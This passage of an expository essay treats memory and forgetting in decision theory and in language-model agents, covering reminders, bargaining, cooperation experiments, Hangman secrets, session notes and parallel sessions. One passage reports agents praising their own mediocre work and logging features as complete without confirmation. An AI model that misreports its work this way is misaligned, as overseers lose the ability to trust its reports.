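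The same condition applies when the reader is another person, such as the nurse on the next shift, or is a new model that replaces an AI agent's old one between sessions. An employer can get more notes written by making them easier to write or by rewarding the writer for what happens later.

### A reminder that makes delay safe

When preferences change, even a free and reliable reminder can leave the agent worse off. Suppose a task brings a benefit of 20 later and costs 6 if the agent does it today or 8 if it waits until tomorrow, the last day the task can be done. The agent has a one-half chance of forgetting the task overnight.

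The agent halves later payoffs, so acting today is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If it waits and remembers, it will do the task tomorrow, because by then the comparison will be between 10 and 8. Seen from today, waiting is worth

(1/2)(1/2)(20 − 8) = 3,

and the agent acts today. With a reminder it is sure to remember, so waiting is worth (1/2)(12) = 6, and it puts the task off. Without the discount on later payoffs, its result falls from 14 to 12.

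| Chance of forgetting overnight | Value of waiting, seen from today | What the agent does | Undiscounted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Waits | 12 |
| 1/4 | 4.5 | Waits | 9 |
| 1/2 | 3 | Acts today | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | Acts today | 14 |

The agent acts at once if its chance of forgetting is above 1/3, because it is too likely to forget if it waits. A reminder therefore harms an agent this forgetful, but it helps one with a 1/4 chance of forgetting, since that agent would have waited anyway.

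Whether the agent accepts the reminder depends on when someone offers it. The evening before, both days are in the future and the agent halves the value of both, so it compares 7 without the reminder to 6 with it and refuses. In the morning, it compares 4 without the reminder to 6 with it and accepts. A reminder that arrives unexpectedly tomorrow does no harm, because the agent has already acted by then.

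### Reminders and deadlines

Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, builds a general model of this problem. An agent can do a task once, with an immediate cost and a benefit in the next period. In each period it has a fixed chance of forgetting the task, after which it never remembers without help. Some agents know about their present bias, while naive ones expect to be free of it from tomorrow on. An agent may also overestimate its memory. Ericson evaluates the results as in the table above, without the extra discount on later payoffs.

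If the cost never changes, an agent without present bias acts immediately and its memory makes no difference. A naive agent acts immediately only if it thinks it is likely to forget. Otherwise it waits until the deadline, and if there is no deadline it never acts.

An agent that knows about its bias can also do worse with a better memory. Suppose the task always costs 6 and brings 20, there is no deadline, and the agent again halves later payoffs. In one equilibrium Ericson describes, the agent acts each day with whatever probability makes it indifferent between acting and waiting. If it has a 60% chance of remembering the task from one day to the next, then by his formula it acts with probability 0.89 each day, and its average result is 13.3. With a 90% chance of remembering, it acts with probability only 0.15, and the average falls to 8.9.

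The task may instead be harder on some days than others, so waiting for an easier day has some value. Better memory then always helps an agent without present bias, but it can help or harm an agent with present bias. In both versions of the model, unexpected reminders never harm the agent, because they improve its memory without changing its plans.

Ericson also lets the agent write the task down, at a cost, after which it will never forget. An agent with accurate beliefs and no present bias writes at once if it writes at all, so forgetting can never reduce its payoff by more than the cost of writing. A naive agent can lose more. It writes today only if the gain, multiplied by the weight it gives to later payoffs, is above the cost, which is the condition *dG* > *c* again. But it thinks that tomorrow it will apply the condition with *d* equal to 1. If the gain is between *c* and *c*/*d*,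 it plans every day to write the task down tomorrow and never does.

Overconfidence makes this worse, since an agent that expects to remember sees little reason to leave a note. In an earlier experiment by Ericson, people could claim a payment later if they remembered to. Their choices implied that they expected at least a 75% chance of claiming it, but only about half did.

The best time for a single unexpected reminder also depends on present bias. In Ericson's numerical example, the agent has 15 periods to act and a 90% chance of remembering the task from one period to the next. An agent without present bias has usually acted by the fourth period unless it has forgotten, and a reminder is most useful then. A reminder helps a naive agent that discounts later payoffs by an extra 20% most in the last period, because after an earlier one the agent would probably put the task off and forget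 again. For the same reason, a shorter deadline can make the naive agent better off.

These results come from a model, and in practice forgetting and reluctance are hard to separate. *Appointments* (2021), a field study of HIV testing among men, cites an estimate that reminders explain a third of the extra testing that an appointment produces. The study suggests that a social commitment to turn up may explain some of the rest.

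### Keeping things from oneself

A writer who disagrees with the reader may also care about what the note makes the reader do. Suppose someone will decide tomorrow whether to indulge in something that gives him 4 at once and does harm later. The harm is equally likely to be 6 or 12, but tomorrow he will count only half of it. If he doesn't know which it is, he will expect 4.5 and abstain. He will also abstain if he knows it is 12, but if he knows it is 6, he will count it as 3 and indulge, which is a loss of 2 by today's valuation. Finding out would therefore lower his average result from 0 to −1, so today he would rather not know, even if the information is free. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), Carrillo and Mariotti showed that people with changing preferences can avoid information for this reason.

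A person who knows the facts can still try to keep them from her later self by leaving no note. Bénabou and Tirole analyse this possibility in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002). A person who tends to give up too easily wants her later self to be confident, so she has a reason to forget bad news about her ability. But her later self knows this and may not assume there was no bad news just because she remembers none.

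For example, a student will decide tomorrow whether to start a project. The effort counts as a loss of 7, and the later benefit is 20 if she has talent and 10 if she doesn't. Today she wants to do the project in either case. Tomorrow she will give the benefit half as much weight and start only if it then seems worth more than 7. Today she takes a test, which gives a bad result if and only if she lacks talent. She will forget the result by tomorrow unless she writes it down.

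Suppose bad results come half the time. If she records them all, she starts only when she has talent and averages (1/2)(13) = 6.5. If she never records them, she learns nothing from a blank page. She then expects a benefit of 15, counts it as 7.5, and starts every time, averaging 8. She gains by hiding the bad results, even though she knows she hides them.

Now suppose bad results come 70% of the time. If she hides them all, she expects 13 when she sees a blank page, but she counts that as 6.5 and never starts. Recording every bad result would bring her (0.3)(13) = 3.9 on average, but she can't stick to that policy. If a blank page reliably meant talent, she would leave the page blank after a bad result too, to get herself to start. She would be better off with a notebook that recorded the results automatically.

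An agent whose preferences stay the same has no such trouble. It may misread its notes, but it never gains by misleading their reader.

### When it pays to be seen to forget

Memory can also be a handicap when other people respond to it. The investment bot Bobble lost its customer because she knew it would remember when the trial period was over. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask what agents could gain by forgetting on purpose and letting others see that they had. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and work through its effect on a series of games.

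In one example, credited to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day, and it is worth the same amount to him on both days. The shopkeeper knows only that this amount is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Her stock costs her nothing.

If she remembers whether he bought on the first day, she can adjust the second day's price. Let her first price be *p*. The customer knows that buying will reveal that he values the item highly. In equilibrium, he buys on the first day only if it is worth at least 2*p* to him. She then charges 2*p* on the second day if he bought and *p* if he didn't. A customer who values the item at exactly 2*p* gains *p* by buying on the first day and nothing on the second. If he waits, he also gains *p*, so he is indifferent. Her expected revenue is

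(1 − 2*p*)(*p* + 2*p*) + *p*·*p* = 3*p* − 5*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 0.3, where it is 0.45.

If the seller forgets the customer overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days. He has no reason to hold back, so he buys on both days if the item is worth at least 0.5 to him, and her expected revenue is 0.5. Forgetting therefore raises her expected revenue by 0.05. As with Bobble, a promise to ignore her memory would not help, so the customer must be sure that she has really forgotten. If he suspects that she has kept a note of his name, he will hold back as before.

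People cannot usually prove that they have forgotten something, but software may be able to. Schlegel and Sun point to trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside. A program there could read confidential information, use it once and delete it. Someone buying a secret could then have the program inspect it before they paid, and the program would delete it if the sale fell through. The protection is imperfect, since researchers have shown ways to extract data from such environments.

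Sometimes forgetting helps only if several people do it together. In another of their examples, gangsters kill a shop owner who offers too little, so that the next owner will be afraid to do the same. If only one owner forgets the earlier killings, the gangsters still have a reason to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget, the gangsters gain nothing from a reputation and accept low offers.

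### Bargaining without knowing the round

An absent-minded negotiator can gain from forgetting without choosing to forget. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) studies a model in which a proposer and a respondent have a fixed number of rounds to agree on one of two plans. The proposer prefers one plan and the respondent prefers the other. In each round, the proposer offers a plan and the respondent accepts or refuses it. If they never agree, both get nothing.

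If he can count the rounds, he will accept either plan in the last one, because refusing would leave him with nothing. She therefore holds out for her own plan, and he accepts it at once. If he can't tell one round from another, he may refuse her plan even in the last round because he thinks another is coming. She knows this, so she may have to concede.

When both sides are patient enough, the model has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, she offers her own plan and he accepts it immediately, as before. In the second, she offers his plan immediately because he would refuse hers. In the third, she offers her own plan in every round until the last, when she sometimes concedes, and he accepts her plan only some of the time.

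Suppose there are two rounds, each side gets 2 from its preferred plan and 1 from the other, and delay doesn't reduce these payoffs. In the equilibrium with delay, he accepts her plan half the time, and she concedes in the second round half the time. When she offers her own plan, he thinks there is a 4/5 chance that this is the first round. Refusing is worth 5/4 to him on average in the first round and 0 in the second, so it is worth (4/5)(5/4) = 1 overall, the same as accepting.

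| Outcome | His payoff | Her payoff | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can count the rounds | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absent-minded, she gets her plan | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absent-minded, he gets his plan | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Absent-minded, with delay | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1/8 |

The forgetful negotiator never does worse than he would with a good memory, and he may do better. He would lose this advantage if the other negotiator could see that he was keeping a tally of the rounds. In the equilibrium with delay, his gain is smaller than her loss, because one negotiation in eight fails.

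Like Aumann and colleagues' driver, the respondent takes his behaviour in other rounds as fixed. Wittbrodt proves that the result is the same as if the respondent had chosen a single probability of acceptance in advance and kept to it throughout. This can matter even when nobody is forgetful. For example, a union committee may know the date but have a mandate that lists the offers it can accept without reference to the time left.

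The advantage is less secure when the two sides divide a sum of money. The proposer can then make small early concessions, and delay occurs in the model only when neither side minds waiting at all.

### Language models with longer histories

Theorists usually expect memory to help people cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because it lets them reward good behaviour and punish bad. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, and were told that another round was 99% likely to follow each one. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

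Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. The drops ranged from slight to nearly total. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the 28 combinations.

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
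| Public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The models usually cooperated less with no history than with a short one. Long histories reduced cooperation because of what they contained. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. The prompt was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried.

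Explicit reasoning often made the fall in cooperation worse. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds of the trust game, it cooperated every time if it gave only its decision, but 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. At 80 rounds, this raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the examples that passed their filter ended in a cooperative choice, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

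The shopkeeper and the negotiator gain from forgetting because the other side knows about it and responds. Liu and colleagues' models may instead have used their records badly. A player who sees 80 rounds could choose to act only on the last two, much as the driver can ignore an old slip. When a model that saw two rounds played a copy that saw 80, the copy with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. All seven models were open and much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, which may handle long histories differently.

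In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), a smaller amount of memory was enough to nearly end cooperation in a simulation. A hundred agents, all run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. When the agents had assigned personalities, they cooperated 90% of the time with no memory, 26% when they could see their last meeting with each neighbour, and 8% when they could see the last three. Without assigned personalities, cooperation largely held up. Agents with no memory did well here, unlike most of Liu and colleagues' models, but they could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating.

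## An AI agent whose memory ends with the session

In those games, the experimenters chose how much history the language models saw. An AI agent that works on a long job has to keep its own history. Such an agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or send messages. It works in separate runs, called sessions. The model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones and has only its context, the text it can read when it acts, to work from. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat reported.

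Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on a program for a week without notes. On Monday it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. It is absent-minded in the same sense as the driver.

### Files, logs and memory tools

Many agents keep their notes in ordinary text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads two kinds of notes at the start of every session. People write the first kind, which holds standing instructions such as how to build and test the program. The agent writes the second kind, which records things like users' corrections and project deadlines and leaves out whatever the agent can work out from the code. Claude Code can date these notes, as the driver might date his slips. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index, whichever comes first, and the agent has to open the more detailed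 files itself.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes another method. The model issues commands to view, create, change or delete files in one directory, and the developer's application carries them out. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that it may lose its context at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends using the first session to set up a progress log and a list of features to build. In each later session, the model reads both before starting work and updates the log before the session ends.

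An earlier version of this method kept the feature list in a structured data format. According to AI Engineer (2026), the developers chose it because their models were less likely to overwrite it than formatted text. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that anyone can build a working agent of this kind in an evening with a short script and one such file. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the method recoverable, secure and easier to monitor.

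The software around the model can write the record for it. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, this software logs every event outside the model's context. (Anthropic calls this log the "session", which is not how this section uses the word.) If the software crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also reread any part of the log later. If the agent condenses its context into a summary and nobody stores the original, it has to choose what to discard for good before it knows what it will need. Sometimes an agent needs to keep very little. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025), agents in a maze where the only clue comes at the start needed to hold just two observations, however long the corridor.

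### Sessions as exits

In a decision tree, each session is a visit to a decision point, and sessions that start with the same context belong to the same information set. The agent cannot tell these sessions apart, however much the world has changed between them. An agent that can start two sessions of one job with the same context is absent-minded. A note that changes the context of the second session splits the information set in two.

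Suppose a job needs two sessions of work. At the end of each session, the agent either submits the result or leaves the job open for another. Submitting in the first session is worth 0, because the work is only half done, and submitting in the second is worth 4. If the agent submits in neither, an employee finishes the job by hand, which is worth 1. The agent gets the same instructions each time, keeps no notes, and cannot tell from the files how much work it has already done.

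This is the same problem the driver faces. Without a note, the agent's best plan is to leave the job open with probability 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. If the agent writes "first session finished" in a progress log, the payoff rises to 4.

A note helps only if it is in the agent's context before the agent has to choose. If the notes of two sessions differ only after line 200 of the index, both sessions start in the same information set, and the agent can tell them apart only by opening the file and reading further. Reading is therefore also an action, and an agent that habitually skips it is like a driver who never checks which pocket the coin is in.

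### An empty notebook

When an agent first looks in an empty memory directory, Anthropic's tool returns an empty listing, not an error. An empty listing may well mean that this is the first session, but it may also mean that an earlier session stopped before writing anything or that a user deleted the notes. Anthropic advises developers to periodically delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. Claude Code keeps an agent's notes on one machine, so a session on another machine won't have them.

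Suppose the agent always leaves the job open when it finds no notes, and one note in ten goes missing. For every 100 first sessions that start with an empty notebook, 10 second sessions do too, so an agent that finds no notes should put the chance that it has been here before at 1/11. With these payoffs, it should still leave the job open, because notes survive 9/10 of the time and the choice only requires a survival rate above 5/9.

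An interruption can also leave the log wrong, because the agent acts and records the action in separate steps. Suppose the agent sends a customer a message and then writes "message sent" in its log. If the session stops between the two steps, the agent sends the message again in the next session. If the agent writes the log entry first and the session stops before it sends the message, the customer never receives it. The better order depends on whether sending the message twice is worse than not sending it.

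A note may also be wrong when it is written. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre, and that using a separate agent as the judge worked better. An agent's log entry that a feature is complete is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic recommends marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works.

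### One model at every exit

Economists who wanted to test the driver's problem struggled to make people forget. To make an AI agent forget, an experimenter only has to start a new session with the same text. Tewolde and colleagues point out that when imperfect recall matters for such agents, it is clear what they will remember, whereas human memory is harder to predict.

An AI agent also has more reason than a person to connect its choices at different visits. When two sessions have the same context, the same model produces the same probabilities in both. A developer who adjusts the model therefore changes what it does in both sessions, and so chooses a single rule for both. As with Aumann and colleagues' driver, the choice in one session still does not alter the choice in the other.

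If the agent can randomise, it may not matter whether it treats its choices as linked. It matters if the developer has set the model to always give its most probable answer, because the agent then cannot randomise, like the driver without a coin. If it takes its other choice as fixed, it has no stable choice, and if it treats the two choices as one, it leaves the job open.

Even when the model does randomise, the operator partly controls the probabilities through a setting called temperature, which determines how strongly the model favours its more probable answers. Suppose the model would leave the job open with probability 2/3 at a temperature of 1, and that a single word determines the choice. At a temperature of 0.3, the odds of leaving it open rise from 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The agent then leaves the job open 91% of the time, and its average payoff falls from 1.33 to 1.16. The effect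 is harder to predict if the model reasons before it answers, because it then draws many words at random. A tool that generates random numbers would be a more dependable way to randomise.

### Who sits in the bar

The driver makes his plan before he sets off, but an AI agent's session begins when it already has a decision to make, so somebody else may have done the planning. Training shapes the model's general habits, and the operator writes the instructions for the job. In the coding system that the engineer at Anthropic built, a planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification before another agent started coding.

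If the plan is in the context of every session, the agent meets the standard assumption that the driver remembers what he decided in the bar, but it may still not follow the plan. Anthropic describes its instruction files as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance, so they serve only as reminders. To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to install a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point, which commits the agent to that part of the plan.

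Instructions can also conflict, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick one arbitrarily when they do. If successive sessions pick different instructions, the agent is like someone who has two equally good plans and forgets which one he was following. Either plan might work well if every session followed it, but a mixture may not.

A developer who chooses the plan by measuring results can average payoffs over jobs, which favours the best plan. If the developer instead gives each session the final payoff of its job and averages over sessions, jobs with two sessions count twice, and the developer chooses a probability of about 0.53 instead of 2/3. This is the same mistake that an evidential thirder makes at the exit, except that the developer makes it when choosing the plan in advance.

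### Other hands on the notes

The driver keeps his coin in his own pocket, but users of Claude Code can edit or delete the agent's notes at any time. Later sessions can also overwrite them, and AI Engineer points out that a structured format does not prevent this. If someone changes the notes without regard to what the agent will do, we can treat the change as a chance move, like the wind that takes the slip. Someone who changes them to influence the agent is another player. The agent can still do as well as it would without notes if it plans to ignore them, but it will plan to do so only if it suspects the edits.

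The reader of a note may also be a different model from its writer. The engineer at Anthropic had earlier worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared what it believed was its context limit. To correct this, the engineer started fresh sessions with a structured handoff note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so the engineer stopped restarting sessions. An instruction written to correct the older model would no longer have been needed. Claude Code now has a command that searches a user's files for, among other things, instructions written for older models.

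A change of model also weakens an inference that saves the driver some writing. An agent can work out a forgotten action from its plan, but only if it knows which rule it was following. A new model that assumes its predecessor acted as it would itself may reconstruct the wrong action. An operator who expects to change models should therefore have the agent record what it did, including the actions it took as planned. (If the new model also has different aims, even a complete record may not lead it to carry on with the plan.)

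### Two sessions at once

An operator can start several sessions at the same moment, which has no counterpart on the motorway. Suppose a customer is waiting for a reply, and two sessions start together with the same context. Exactly one of them should send the message. If each sends it with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is

2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 1/2. Any rule the two sessions share gives both the same *p*, so they cannot do better.

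More sessions make the problem harder. If each of *n* sessions independently sends the message with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one sends it is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*.

| Sessions | Best probability of sending | Chance that exactly one sends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.387 |
| Very many | close to 0 | about 0.368 |

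We can draw the two sessions one after the other in a tree, in either order, because neither observes the other. Both decision points belong to one information set, so the pair counts as a single absent-minded agent. Tewolde and colleagues think it can be useful to treat many copies of the same program this way. Their example is a recommendation system on many people's phones, whose copies cannot communicate during the day. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the operator learns very little about what else they might like. If each copy randomizes independently, the content can vary between users.

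Consecutive sessions without notes also succeed only half the time. With a reliable note they always succeed, because the first session finds no note, sends the message and records that it did so, and the second reads the record and does nothing. The note therefore raises the probability of success from 1/2 to 1. If the note survives only with probability *q*, the agent should always write one saying whether it sent the message or left it for the next session. A session that finds no note should send the message with probability 1/2, and the agent then succeeds with probability (1 + *q*)/2.

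A note does not help parallel sessions if each has to act before it can read what the other wrote. The operator could give the two sessions different contexts, for example by numbering them and telling only the first to reply. Alternatively, each session could try to create a file called "reply claimed" and send the message only if that succeeds. In the recommended version of Anthropic's memory tool, a request to create a file returns an error if the file already exists, so exactly one session will send the message as long as the application handles the requests one at a time. But Anthropic also allows developers to let a second request overwrite the file. Both attempts would then appear to succeed, and the customer would get two replies.

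Even without notes, there is no conflict between plan and choice in this example, although the agent fails half the time. If the other session sends the message half the time, sending it and not sending it are equally good. A session that could reset the rule for both sessions would face the same problem as the planner and would again choose to send it half the time.

### A word forgotten between turns

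An agent can lose information within a single conversation too. Many models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and standard chat interfaces discard it after each turn. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) study the consequences in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, and the player guesses letters and learns where they occur. A model that plays host and chooses its word in hidden reasoning has lost the word by the next turn, although it can still read everything both sides have said.

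Baldelli and colleagues call Hangman a private state interactive task. In such a task, the agent privately chooses a secret at the start, and a fixed rule determines every reply from the secret and the conversation so far. They argue that no agent relying on the public conversation alone can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. As long as two words fit the conversation, some question requires a different reply for each. The agent sees the same conversation whichever word it chose, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both cases and cannot guarantee a correct reply in both.

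The proof assumes that the agent might have chosen either word. A host that always plays "planet" satisfies both definitions without any private memory. Its answers all fit one word, and the conversation does not reveal that word until the guesses have ruled out the others. As with any deterministic plan, the host has nothing to record. A host that picks the word at random does need a note, just as Bob did when he tossed a coin for his advance move. Random choice is useful because anyone who plays twice against a host that always uses "planet" will win easily the second time.

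Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models stick to one secret. A simple program played four turns against the model, and the experimenters then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret. In the others they asked whether it was a particular word. The five candidate words all fitted the earlier answers, and one of them was the word revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it had not given the secret away earlier, said yes to the revealed word and said no to the rest. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. The experimenters ran each combination of method, model and game 50 times.

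The branches are like parallel sessions, because in each one the model has no access to its answers in the others. If it said yes to each candidate with probability *p*, it would pass with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴, which is at most 8.2%. Models without any extra memory scored between 2% and 12% at Hangman.

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, for two of the four models.

| Memory | Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B | Hangman, Qwen3-32B | Illness, GPT-OSS-120B | Illness, Qwen3-32B |
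|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 12 | 4 | 26 | 12 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | 6 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82 | 94 | 54 | 16 |
| Private note, model decides when to write | 72 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Private note, rewritten every turn | 98 | 92 | 96 | 18 |

Mem0 and three similar systems scored at most 14% at Hangman. They save and search what is said in the conversation, which never included the secret word. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems did no better than the unaided models. That is true of Hangman but less clear for the illness game, where Mem0 raised one model's score from 26% to 50%.

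A private note, visible to the model at every turn but hidden from the player, usually solved the problem. It typically took fewer than 100 tokens (short pieces of text), about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the hidden reasoning. The note worked better when the software made the model rewrite it after every turn than when the model decided for itself. This held for all four models in both games, and the difference was largest for Qwen3-32B at Hangman. If an agent doesn't write notes reliably, requiring it to update them on a fixed schedule can help more than just giving it a place to write.

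Qwen3-32B failed at the illness game even with the note, often because it named the illness in public, a problem that better memory does not fix. The study covers only two short games and four open models, so it doesn't show how much a private note would help in a long task.

### Traces that the work leaves behind

An agent that isn't sure whether it has sent a message may not need a log, because it can check the outbox. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such traces. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular, different observation earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds down the corner of a page when she stops. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she once saw it unfolded.

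A slip on the dashboard is an artifact if every slip comes from the current trip, even if some slips blow away. A driver who sees such a slip knows that he has passed an exit. He can't tell whether he has passed one if the dashboard is empty, because a slip may have blown away, or if the slip he sees may be left over from yesterday.

Their main theorem concerns an agent's history, the list of its observations and actions so far. If a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one earlier observation and still predict its next observation equally well. The proof splits the history's information about the next observation into what the shortened history provides and what the dropped observation adds. The second part is zero because the artifact already determines the dropped observation. If several artifacts point to different observations, the agent can drop one observation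 for each.

The proof requires the artifact to establish both that the earlier observation happened and when. The theorem concerns prediction and does not show how much an artifact raises the agent's payoff. Martin and colleagues leave to future work the case of traces that are only probably right.

In the experiments, simulated agents learned to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. An agent saw at most its own cell and the eight around it, which differed only in faint random patterns, and it earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. The experimenters measured an agent's memory by the number of weights it could adjust as it learned, and tested whether a smaller agent that could see a path on the ground did as well as a larger one that could not.

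The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs for their simpler type of agent.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn in | Random path drawn in | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,085 |

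An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path to the goal earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. But the experimenters had drawn this path, so it was closer to a map than to a record of the agent's past. Random paths and a set of geometric landmarks also helped agents with 64 weights or more, so the agents were doing more than following a line to the goal.

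The fading trail is the closest comparison to a note, because the agent's own movements produced it. Marks appeared along the agent's route, and random parts of them vanished over time. An agent with 256 weights and a trail earned a reward of 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 earned by an agent with 400 weights and no trail. This comparison overstates the trail's benefit, because without a trail the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256. The trail raised the reward of the agent with 256 weights by about 11% and made no clear difference at 64 weights. Martin and colleagues tested only the simpler agents with the fading trail, because conventional deep-learning agents failed to learn a good rule in that setting.

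The agents got no reward for leaving a trail and had no choice about it, so this kind of trace doesn't depend on an agent bothering to write. But an agent's weights hold what it has learned over many attempts, so the experiments show that a trail can replace some of that learning, not whether an agent can recover what it forgot between sessions. The trails also show where an agent has been but not which way it was going. A coding agent usually has better traces, such as the dated history of changes to a program, which is why Claude Code's notes can leave out what the code already shows.

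### When the inconsistency disappears

If sessions run one after another, and in each one the agent reads a complete and reliable record of what it observed and did in earlier ones, it has perfect recall across the whole job. As long as its aims stay the same, its choices will match its plan, whatever the payoffs. A log that the software keeps automatically comes closest to providing perfect recall, if the agent consults it and can find the relevant part.

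An agent can keep a shorter record if every session knows the plan and follows it without randomising. It can then work out its past actions from its observations, so it needs to record only those observations and any action it might otherwise repeat. Language models often don't meet this condition, because they draw their answers at random and sometimes depart from their instructions. An agent built on one should also record its actions, which lets a new model that follows a different rule use the same record.

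When notes may go missing, whether the best plan is time-consistent depends on the payoffs. In the two-session job, it is time-consistent if the note survives at least 5/9 of the time. Below that, a session that finds an empty notebook would want to change the rule for itself and for any later session that also finds one. But a changed rule that later sessions could read would itself be a note. The driver's conflict therefore matters in practice only if a session can change a setting that governs later sessions but that they cannot read. For example, the software might store a probability of leaving the job open and apply it automatically.

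If a session can randomise and can change only its own action, it has no reason to depart from the best plan, even without notes. If it can't randomise and its contexts are identical, it faces the absent-minded driver's unstable choice, unless it treats all its choices as a single decision. A note that lets it tell the contexts apart removes the instability.

Parallel sessions can be consistent and still do badly. The two that share a customer's message have no reason to change their rule, but they fail half the time until the operator gives them different contexts or a marker that only one of them can claim.
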